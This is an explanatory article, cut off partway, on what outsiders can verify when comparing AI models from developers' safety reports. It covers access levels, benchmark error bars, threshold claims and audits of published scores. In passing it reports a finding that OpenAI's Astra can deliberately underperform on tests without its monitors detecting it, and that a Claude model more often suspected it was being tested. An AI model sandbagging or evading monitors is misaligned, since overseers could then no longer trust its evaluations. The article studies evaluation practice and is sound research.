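# Judging a closed-weight AI model by its safety report: what outsiders can check when capabilities are compared

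## What does a capability comparison need, and what does each side supply?

A large language model generates text or code by running a user's input through billions or trillions of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model. Some developers publish them, while others keep them private and publish a safety report, in which the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies may call this report a system card, a model card or a safety whitepaper.

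Suppose someone claims that model B is more capable than model A. An outsider who wants to check this can download A, but its developer has written only a thin report about it. B has a long safety report, but its weights are not public.

Open-weight developers can also withhold information. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of its model Kimi K3 with a technical report, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. But the chip company NVIDIA's page for the model lists the size of the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. A closed model's card can be long and still omit details of how the model was built. The card for Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, runs to more than 200 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Its predecessor, Fable 5,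 also had a long card, yet *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists that model's parameter count, architecture and training data as undisclosed. Claims that one model beats another are routine. For example, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026, with 65 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard.

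### Open, closed and the kinds of access

An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, though its training data and code are usually not public. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. (*Open and Closed* (2026), from the analyst firm RedMonk, uses "open weight" more narrowly, for downloadable models whose licence restricts their use.) The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and outsiders can reach the model only through a service, if at all. The service that matters for testing is the API, the interface through which a program sends queries to a hosted model and receives its answers. For example, a script can use an API to submit a thousand exam questions overnight and store the replies.

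With black-box access, an outsider can only send queries and see outputs, such as the model's answer of C to a multiple-choice question. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as output probabilities. If the model gave C a probability of 55% and B 40%, its answer looks close to a guess. With white-box access, the outsider has the weights and internal states, and can trace which internal values respond to the question or train the model further on chemistry and ask again. Each level includes the access of the levels before it, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out.

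A safety report belongs to a separate category, which Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) call "outside-the-box" access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. The category covers information about how a developer built and deployed a system, and they count a model card as a limited example. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also distinguish access to a model from information about it. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an informative audit needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. That argument is about audits, but the reason seems to apply to rankings too, since a reader who has only the report is studying a description of B's behaviour written by B's developer.

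### What the claim asserts

The claim "B is more capable than A" is neither true nor false until someone names the tasks. Even then, it implies that both models did the same tasks, that the versions are known, that the test conditions and effort were comparable, that the gap is larger than the error, and that nobody chose which scores to report after seeing them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, an older benchmark, has 164 programming problems, and a model's score is the share it solves. Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tasks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to Artificial Analysis's run of one part of MATH-500, a smaller version of the original test. That score is not directly comparable to a rival's score on the whole of MATH.

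The tasks should also be new to both models. If a model's training data contains test questions or answers, which is called contamination, the test measures memory. For example, a model trained on the worked solution to an olympiad problem may reproduce it and fail on the next problem. RedMonk lists contamination first among its caveats about benchmarks. Neither side tends to disclose its training data, so documents seldom show whether a test is contaminated. The usual way to avoid contamination is to use a private test set, whose makers keep the questions unpublished.

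Both open-weight and closed-weight models change between versions, which complicates comparisons. The French company Mistral trained its open-weight Large 4 for three more weeks after the preview, then published the weights of the improved version, as the Russian site ixbt.com reported in *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). A score for the preview is therefore not a score for the published model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, count three dated versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a default that could change at each release. They also point out that a hosted service contains more than a model. For example, according to the LessWrong review of Fable 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share the same underlying model, but Anthropic adds classifiers to Fable, which are programs that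 screen what passes through. Anyone who queries Fable therefore measures the model and the classifiers together.

A comparison also needs a harness, the software around a model during a test, which covers prompts, tools, memory, number of attempts and scoring. The number of attempts alone can outweigh a real difference between models. A model that solves each task half the time scores 50% with one try, and about 94% if the harness accepts any success in four independent tries. Reasoning effort is also part of the harness. Mistral Large 4 has three reasoning settings, from Low to High, and a table entry that reads "Large 4" could refer to any of them. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by rewriting the prompt, supplying a code interpreter or allowing more time to reason. A developer knows its own model better than a rival's and has more motive to elicit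 its best performance. Even an honest developer may therefore compare a well-prepared B with an A on default settings.

### The size of the error

A perfectly run test still gives a noisy score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool; another draw would have produced a somewhat different result. The standard error is the typical size of this chance deviation. For questions with only right and wrong answers it is

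SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions. Take a score of 85% on 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, a widely used science test. The product 0.85 × 0.15 is 0.1275; dividing by 198 and taking the square root gives 0.025, or about 2.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 80% to 90%.

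Suppose A has this 85% and B scores 90% on the same questions, with a standard error of 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, or 3.3 points. The interval for B's lead then runs from −1.5 to +11.5 points. Because it includes zero, an outsider who has only the two printed percentages cannot rule out that chance produced the lead.

Someone who has both models' answers to every question can estimate the difference more precisely. Models tend to get the same hard questions wrong, so Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which cancels much of the effect of shared difficulty. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 2.4 points and the interval for B's lead becomes 0.4 to 9.6, which excludes zero. The two total scores are not enough for this calculation,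 but an outsider with the weights or an API can generate the answer-level results it requires.

The simple formula underestimates the standard error when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 points with the simple formula and 1.34 after allowing for the grouping. Neither calculation accounts for contamination or a test harness that favours one model, which shift a score without widening its confidence interval. Even setting those problems aside, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks in the public comparison that *evalci* (2026) reanalyses are not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

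Selective reporting makes this worse. If two equally capable models, A and B, are compared on twenty independent benchmarks, the probability that B "significantly" beats A on at least one of them is about 40% at the usual 5% level. A developer that reported only that benchmark would mislead readers even though the score was accurate. Developers can avoid this by fixing the list of tests beforehand or publishing every result. But Reuel and colleagues observe that developers report an inconsistent set of evaluations, and a reader cannot easily tell whether a missing test was left out of the report or never run.

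### Four situations

How much of this an outsider can establish depends on what the developer has released. Sometimes that is only a report, as when Claude Mythos 5 went first to selected partners and everyone else could read about it but not query it. Current closed models usually come with a report and an API. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra among that month's API-only releases. A "weights only" release is a download with little documentation. Weights with a full report would be best, but Kimi K3 falls short of this because it has a technical report but its data is undisclosed.

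| Requirement | Report only | Report and API | Weights only | Weights and full report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | Only if the developer ran them | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Known version | On the developer's word | In part: the service can change | Yes | Yes |
| Comparable harness and effort | As far as the report describes them | In part: hidden prompts and filters remain | Yes, though good settings take work | Yes, with the developer's settings as a guide |
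| Known error | Rough estimate from score and number of questions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores not chosen afterwards | No way to tell | Yes, for the outsider's own tests | Yes, for the outsider's own tests | Yes, and for the developer's tests if it lists them all |

A's thin report hinders a ranking less than it might seem to, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can produce the scores that A's developer left out and can run A under whatever conditions B's report describes. Outsiders can't fill gaps in B's report this way. If B's developer omits the number of attempts, for example, they can't recover it by testing A. Such omissions are common. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark results in their collection lacked at least one basic detail needed for a rerun.

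Testing a model from its weights also has drawbacks. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, which take up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits each, far too much for an ordinary computer to run. Without good documentation, an outsider may also choose poor settings, which will lower A's score more often than raise it. The downloaded model also differs from the hosted service. Mistral warns that the safeguards on its API do not come with the weights, so a test of A's weights against B's hosted service compares an unfiltered model with a filtered one.

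Michaelov and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for scientific work. They consider an open-weight model sufficient for model comparison, but a closed one sufficient only "in principle", because its version can change and outsiders cannot separate the model from the product around it. They define a closed model strictly, as a chat window that takes text and returns text, so an API with dated versions comes somewhat closer to being sufficient. They also accept that researchers could compare closed models as finished products if providers kept versions stable, though without learning why one beats the other. That may be enough for a customer choosing between two services.

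### Documents for a release decision

B's long report helps less than its length suggests, partly because it was written for another purpose. The form goes back to Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper for a conference in January 2019. They proposed a one- to two-page record for each released model, with its intended uses and its performance broken down by groups such as age, sex and skin type. Their worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. They also wanted cards to help people compare models, and expected potential users to do so in a well-informed way if cards became standard.

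Today's safety reports mainly support a decision about whether a company may release a model, and under which safeguards. In the card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic states that its testing informed the choice to deploy the model under the company's AI Safety Level 3 standard. In the card for Claude Opus 5, *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judges the new model no more capable overall than its own Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already assessed as very low. That comparison appears to serve the risk assessment, and it doesn't require a rival's model. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again uses an earlier model of its own, comparing Mythos 5.1's hacking skills with those of Opus 5.

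Other companies nonetheless use scores from these documents in rankings. One example appears in *Surge K2.7*, a re-upload that repeats notes from Moonshot's card for the open-weight Kimi K2.6. Moonshot ran its own test of Kimi on the DeepSearchQA benchmark, without software to trim long sessions, and counted any task that exceeded the model's context window as a failure. It took the scores for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7. A reader who wants to rank the four models has to check Anthropic's card to see whether the other three were tested under the same rule.

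## What does a safety report say about capability, and what does it leave out?

Everyday capabilities take up a small part of a current safety report. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 devotes about 40 of its roughly 210 pages to coding, mathematics, office work and similar skills. About 45 more cover the company's risk levels and the model's hacking ability. Most of the rest is about behaviour, such as how the model handles harmful requests and whether it misleads users. The card describes the training data in less than a page, as a "proprietary mix" of internet text, public and private datasets and text from other models.

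Anthropic ran most of the tests in that card itself, but it took most of the scores for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards. Even two cards from one company may not be comparable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that safety scores in older cards generally can't be compared directly with the new ones, because OpenAI changes its datasets, graders and policies over time. The card's scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models, which may differ from the versions OpenAI tested at launch.

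### Nine claims and who could check them

In September 2026, OpenAI published the Astra card and Anthropic published a card for Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the claims below come from the opening summaries, where readers are likely to see them first.

| Model | Claim | Details beside the claim | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Matches or exceeds Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations | Areas of improvement, such as coding and mathematics | Anyone with the API, for benchmarks with public questions |
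| Opus 5.5 | Meets or exceeds Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 on every cyber evaluation in the card | An internal set of tests; the other models are also Anthropic's | Testers who have the same tasks and a version without cyber safeguards |
| Opus 5.5 | Has CB-1 capabilities (known chemical or biological weapons) but not CB-2 (novel ones) | Results close to those of Mythos 5.1, with several of the same weaknesses | Specialists who have a version without biology safeguards; others can only review the argument |
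| Opus 5.5 | AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of Anthropic's development | Internal measures; outside tests gave consistent findings | Someone with Anthropic's internal records |
| Opus 5.5 | Is slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 at running a simulated influence campaign | The test used a "helpful-only" variant with reduced safety training | Someone with that variant |
| Astra | Meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity | A description of the threshold in words | Approved testers with access to the advanced cyber capabilities |
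| Astra | Withstands 99.79% of indirect prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads), up from 96.23% | The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | API users can try their own attacks, but not OpenAI's |
| Astra | Can underperform on a test on purpose without detection | OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors | Someone with those monitors and the model's full reasoning |
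| Astra | Drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol | A simulation with more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Someone with the tasks and the flagging system |

An ordinary customer can properly test only the first claim, which is also the most vaguely worded. The other claims depend largely on tasks, model variants or records that stay inside the company. If Anthropic published the weights of Opus 5.5, specialists could try to remove its safety training and run their own biology tests. But they still couldn't check the claim about the pace of Anthropic's development, because the evidence for it is in the company's records.

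A precise score can also mislead readers about progress. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's training to refuse, with a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that the earlier models should therefore be expected to score lower. In an extreme case, attackers might write a thousand prompts and keep the hundred that defeat model A. Model A would then score close to zero, and model B would beat it even if both were equally weak against fresh prompts. Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied training data for Astra. That reduces the risk that Astra was trained on similar prompts, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. The 95% confidence intervals OpenAI printed don't account for that disadvantage either. Astra also improved on OpenAI's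 second test, which seems fairer because the attackers adapt to each model's answers over several turns.

### Threshold claims

The CB-2 and Critical claims are threshold claims, meaning that they state whether a model has reached a risk level its developer defined. In the card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training make a known weapon, and a CB-2 model as one that could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. OpenAI's levels come from its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, in which Critical is the level above High. A model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if, given suitable tools and access, it can find unknown security holes in many well-defended systems and devise new attacks on them, all without a human directing each step.

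A company may also report that it doesn't know whether a model has reached a given capability level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. By 3 September, it had concluded that Astra had reached that level.

Statements about whether a developer can rule out a capability level are a poor basis for ranking models. Suppose hacking skill had a true scale from 0 to 100, with the Critical level at 60. Tests place model X somewhere between 40 and 65 and model Y between 52 and 58. X's developer cannot rule out the Critical level and Y's developer can, yet Y may well be better at hacking. X's range may be wide only because its developer tested it briefly. A verdict of "not reached" is no more precise, since it fits any model from 0 to 59. Anthropic treats both Opus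 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 as CB-1 models, and its Transparency Hub gives the same label to Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a reader can't use the label to determine which of the three has the most knowledge of biology.

A developer also needs a stronger argument to show that a model has not reached a capability threshold than to show that it has. If a model completes a difficult attack, it has the ability, provided that it didn't cheat or remember the answer. If it fails, the task may be beyond it, but the testers may also have set it up badly or the model may have held back. OpenAI's finding that Astra can underperform undetected makes it harder to argue that a threshold has not been reached, although OpenAI got this result by pushing the model to evade its monitors. Anthropic's monitoring found no case of deliberate underperformance by Mythos 5.1. Its successor, Mythos 5.2, more often expressed suspicion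 that it was being tested than earlier Claude models did, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

A score alone does not determine the verdict. Anthropic had a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1 run a simulated influence campaign, and the result fell within the range Anthropic associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to be saturated (too easy to separate strong models) and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but a company following OpenAI's August practice might have said, on the same evidence, that it could not rule out the model having reached the threshold.

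Astra may be a better hacker than Opus 5.5, but the two September cards don't establish this, because each company applied its own definition to its own model. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, while Anthropic sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities. Results from November don't show which company's newer model is better either, even though both companies worked with Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. GPT-6 Cyber, a security model that OpenAI also rates as Critical, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). A Mozilla engineer said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1. These results can't be compared directly, because one is a count and the other is a ratio to an earlier model. A fair comparison would also need the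 time and computing power used for each search.

Thresholds can also change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards as they appear, points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic had narrowed its description of the risk from novel weapons. The old description covered models that significantly help threat actors in general, and the new one covers only models that can functionally substitute for scarce experts. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach. He also objects that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the card and a revision in its own policy. Readers can check this by comparing the documents. Anthropic's defence is that scarce expertise is what limits the development of novel weapons. Even if that is correct, "not CB-2" meant something different before the change, so the verdicts on older and newer Claude models are not directly comparable.

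Outsiders can at least examine the reasoning behind a threshold claim. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for the verdict that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 and noted that the verdict depends on labor-intensive evaluations, which outsiders would find hard to repeat even if they had the model. The newest automated CB-2 test that the reviewers knew of was an RNA sequence design task from the Opus 4.8 card of May 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejects Anthropic's treatment of one of its risk scenarios for autonomous AI. Such disputes are hard to resolve unless the developer states before testing which result would change its verdict.

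### The tested model and the public product

Many scores in safety reports come from a version of the model that the public can't use. Developers switch off safeguards to learn what the model could do if someone got past them. OpenAI ran its main safety evaluations without system-level safeguards (protections outside the model itself), but left the protections for users under 18 in place when it tested how Astra treats them. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 for some parts of its card and the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for others, and stated which it had used. Anyone citing a score from either card therefore needs to include the configuration that was tested.

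A model's refusals can determine its whole score. On a test called RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. Astra, running under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for defensive security work, refused all of them, ETV Bharat reported. A score of 0% for Astra would be accurate, but it would reflect those refusals and not show how skilled the model is. The gap was much smaller on a test of finding flaws in websites, where GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% and Astra 32%.

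Anthropic avoided this problem in its CVE Rediscovery benchmark by disabling the safeguards on Opus 5.5. The benchmark contains 1,829 vulnerabilities that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, according to Help Net Security. The gap is 8.3 percentage points, or about 150 vulnerabilities. Its standard error, by the simple formula, is about 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But ordinary customers use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, and may get a lower score. Because the vulnerabilities were already public, a reader would also want to know whether either model's training data included them.

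When Fable 5.2's filters block a request about hacking or biology, an older model answers instead (Opus 4.8 for hacking, Opus 5 for biology). An outsider who gives Fable 5.2 a biology exam through the API may therefore be grading Opus 5 on some of the questions.

Unfavourable results need the same care. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests less often than the other models it compared. It ran this test without the public product's additional safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often a customer's malicious request would succeed. Testing without those safeguards makes sense when deciding whether to release a model, because some users will try to get past them, but someone choosing between two services needs scores for the services as sold.

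### An audit of public test results

Reuel and colleagues reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice to decide what a report of test results should contain, and interviewed evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy. Their system, Evaluation Cards, combines records of test runs with descriptions of benchmarks and data about models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. Much of the work was matching names, because one model may appear as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4".

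For each combination of model, benchmark and metric, the researchers looked for the minimum information an outsider would need to rerun the test. Every test needs two settings, the temperature and the token limit. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next token is, where a token is a word or part of a word. The token limit caps the length of an answer. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a model that needs 3,000 to finish a proof fails a problem it could have solved. For agentic tests, in which a model takes many steps with tools, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run.

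| What Reuel and colleagues counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Combinations that lack at least one minimal setting | 96.5% of 50,461 |
| Combinations that lack the token limit | 95.6% |
| Combinations that lack the temperature | 93.9% |
| Agentic combinations that lack the plan and the limits | 100% |
| Average share of basic settings present when a developer and a third party both reported a model's result on a benchmark (180 pairs) | 0.0% for developers, 16.6% for third parties |
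| Pairs of model and benchmark with only one reporting party | 98.2% of 49,865 |
| Groups of results from several organisations that diverge by more than 5% | 94 of 181 (51.9%) |

The last figure covers 181 groups in which several organisations reported on the same metric. Among all the pairs with more than one reporting party, Reuel and colleagues found such a divergence in only 7.2%. The 5% limit also doesn't allow for chance. On a 30-question test, two more correct answers raise a score by 6.7 points, which exceeds the limit. The figure therefore doesn't mean that half of published scores are wrong. Testing whether they are requires controlled reruns.

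The zero for developers may also reflect gaps in the collection, which draws on common testing programs, leaderboards and volunteers. A developer may have stated the temperature in a footnote to its card, but no one copied it into the record. An empty field therefore means that someone who has only the record can't repeat the test under the original conditions. It isn't evidence that the score is wrong or that the developer hid something.

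A full description of a test can also be inaccurate. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The card had described a change to the grading of the BenchCAD benchmark, but the published scores came from runs that did not yet include it. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench 19 days after publishing the model's card, because it had misconfigured the test. A reader probably could not have found either mistake from the card alone.

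Some of the audit's other results matter more for capability comparisons than its headline figures. Results that only the developer had reported were much more common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) and general ones (12.5%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Agentic scores depend heavily on the harness, so results from a second party would be especially useful there. The audit's full list of 28 fields includes a link to a plan that the evaluators registered before testing. Such a plan would help readers detect selective reporting, but that field was empty for every benchmark.

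### What two reporting standards ask for

Developers could report test results using the short form proposed in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. *EvalCards* reviews 68 papers on reporting and finds that the original model card template does not require developers to connect each ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and scoring method, and has no dedicated place for risk assessments.

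An EvalCard first lists the types of input and output the developer tested, such as text or images, and the languages it tested. A claim to support sixty languages is not enough if the developer tested only English. For each ability, the developer then gives the benchmark, score, metric and prompting method. It reports safety results the same way. Another section covers outside risk assessments, with the evaluator's name and a link to the assessment of that version of the model. Dhar and colleagues also want a procedure for challenging a result, with a responsible team and published deadlines for a response.

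Two of the forms they filled in show how much documentation can vary, even among models with public weights. The entry for OLMo 2 7B Instruct lists a score of 85.1 on the mathematics test GSM8K, the metric (exact match) and the prompt style (eight worked examples). For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they could not identify the metric for six of the eleven capability scores, and the sections for safety tests and outside assessments are empty.

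Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for how model reports present tests of chemical and biological capabilities, developers should explain what each test measures, how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions. The last explanation is useful for threshold claims such as "not CB-2", because a reader could then follow how the developer got from mixed scores to a verdict.

Both standards have gaps. Dhar and colleagues don't list temperature or token limits among the EvalCard fields, so a developer could complete an EvalCard and still fail the audit's minimal check. Reuel and colleagues class both EvalCards and STREAM as partial frameworks that lack a format for detailed records of individual test runs.

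### Which omissions have a good reason?

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left GPT-4's size, hardware and training data construction out of its 2023 report on the model. Developers may also withhold test questions because, once published, they can end up in later models' training data.

Security is a good reason to withhold working exploits, instructions for making a pathogen and details that would help people evade a filter. Anthropic published its August 2026 Risk Report in redacted form. But a developer can keep the content of its biology tasks secret and still publish how many there were, the qualifications of the human participants and the margin of error, none of which would help someone make a weapon.

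Developers withhold a model's architecture, training data and training methods as trade secrets. These omissions matter for some purposes, such as checking whether test questions appeared in the training data, but a reader can compare two scores without knowing the parameter count. Secrecy is harder to judge for the harness, the prompts and tools used to run the model in a test, because it affects the score. A developer may have spent months building a harness that brings out the model's best performance, and a rival could copy it if it were published. The developer could still run the model again in a public harness and report both scores.

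Full transcripts are also hard to publish, because rivals could use thousands of them to train models without permission. Anthropic is trying to stop this use of Claude's outputs, which is known as illicit distillation. A developer could instead number the test questions and publish whether its model answered each one correctly. If two developers did this for the same test, anyone could compare their models question by question, which allows a smaller error than comparing overall scores. These lists would not reveal the questions or the models' reasoning.

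The risk of leaks is a reason to keep a test's questions and answers private, but not to hide how the test was run. For example, Anthropic includes the blocklist it used for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, in the appendix to the Fable 5.1 card. The list presumably kept the model away from web pages that might contain answers. Publishing it helps others repeat the test without revealing any questions.

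None of these reasons applies to the sampling settings. If a developer discloses a temperature of 1.0, a limit of 32,000 tokens and five attempts per question, an attacker gains nothing and no test question leaks. A competitor might learn a little about how much computing power the model uses, but API customers can already see the length and cost of its answers.

Habit and the effort of reporting probably explain these gaps better than secrecy does. Independent evaluators have no secrets about the model to protect, yet in the audit's paired reports they supplied only 16.6% of the basic settings. Dhar and colleagues therefore want templates that are easy to complete, and software that drafts the entries from existing technical documents. The software could copy temperature and token limits directly from the test run's configuration.

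## Do developers' own scores hold up when outsiders rerun the tests?

Missing settings make it hard to repeat a developer's test exactly, but an outsider who can use the model can still run the same benchmark and see whether the score is close. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, did this for GPQA Diamond, the 198-question science test. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own result with the published score.

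| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Difference (points) | Epoch's standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 | 0.32 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 | 0.54 |
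| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 | 0.32 |

The p-values come from a z-test, which divides each difference by the standard error. For Llama 4 Maverick, 2.8 divided by 2.8 gives z = 1. If the two scores differed only by chance, a gap at least that large would occur about 32% of the time, so the p-value is 0.32. None of the eight p-values is close to the usual 5% level. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also looked for signs of majority voting but found none. In majority voting, a developer asks each question many times and submits the most common answer.

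This is good news for anyone who has to rely on published scores, but the test is weak. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a single comparison is significant only if the gap is at least roughly 4 to 6 points, and it would miss a true gap of that size about half the time. A developer that overstated its score by two points, or four questions, would almost certainly pass.

Across the eight rows, six differences favour the developer, and the average difference is +0.7 points. The standard error of that average is about 1.0, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, divided by eight. The 95% interval runs from −1.2 to +2.5 points, so developers probably did not habitually exaggerate their scores by three points, though they may have exaggerated by one or two.

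The best guess is that these developers' scores ran about a point high. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch substituted a third party's result that the company endorsed, and that row arguably doesn't belong in a test of developers' own numbers. Epoch's standard errors are also too wide for this comparison because both sides used the same questions, and the differences do scatter less than those errors would suggest. Without Mistral, the seven remaining differences average +1.1 points, with a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.1 when the error is estimated from their scatter. Seven data points are very few, though, and another analyst might not choose to leave out the Mistral row after seeing the results.

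A developer's scores can be this much higher than an outsider's without any dishonesty. Epoch AI runs every model at its default temperature, with a plain prompt and no system prompt, while a developer may know settings that suit its model better. The gap matters only when the rival model is about a point behind.

Epoch's comparison covers one benchmark, GPQA Diamond, and one model per developer, none released after 2025. GPQA Diamond is one of the few benchmarks that many developers report, according to *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026). Its questions are cheap to run and have definite answers, so outsiders would have a good chance of catching a false score. There is less reason to trust a score on a long agentic test that only the developer has run.

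### Broader comparisons from 2026

A wider comparison found a larger gap, with developers' scores averaging 5.0 points higher than outside evaluators' (95% interval 3.5 to 6.6). For SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), Sam Donahue, a fellow in an AI safety research programme, collected 194 pairs of developer and outside scores, each pair for the same model on the same benchmark. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

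The five points are hard to interpret. Donahue used language models to decide which records described the same model and benchmark and, when the records were unclear, whether the test methods matched. Nearly all public records lack basic settings, so the language models must often have had little information to work with. If a developer reported its model's highest reasoning setting and the outsider tested a lower one, the gap would look like exaggeration. SPAR's *How We Built This*, the project's account of its methods, lists other weaknesses: only 15 benchmarks had enough data, the choice of model variants favoured reasoning models, and an audit of the method found 27 problems.

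The project's figures are also hard to reconcile. The methods page presents a pair of scores 0.2 points apart as typical of the average gap, which is 5.0 points. Both figures could be roughly right if a minority of large gaps produced most of the average. For example, if 150 pairs were one point apart and 44 were nineteen points apart, the mean would be about five. Most scores would then be close to accurate, and a minority would be badly wrong or measured under different conditions. For the comparison of American and Chinese developers, Donahue gives a p-value of 0.13 on one page and 0.29 on another. The five-point estimate is therefore a reason to check more benchmarks than GPQA, but a poor basis for subtracting five points from every developer's score.

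In *Coding claims vs hard evidence*, LLM Stats, a website that collects published scores, compared developers' coding results for 49 models with a mixture of verified benchmarks, community results and votes from its own users. The correlation was 0.79, so models with high developer-reported scores usually did well on the other evidence too. But the correlation would be the same if developers had added five points to every model's score, so it can't show whether they all exaggerate by a similar amount.

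If developers all inflate their scores by similar amounts, a ranking based only on those scores would change little. The inflation distorts a comparison more when an outsider tests open-weight model A but takes closed model B's score from its safety report, because only B's score is then inflated.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known failure involves Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights that Meta released in April 2025. In its announcement, Meta cited a score of 1417 on LMArena for an "experimental chat version" of the model. Visitors to LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, enter a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Maverick quickly took second place, according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

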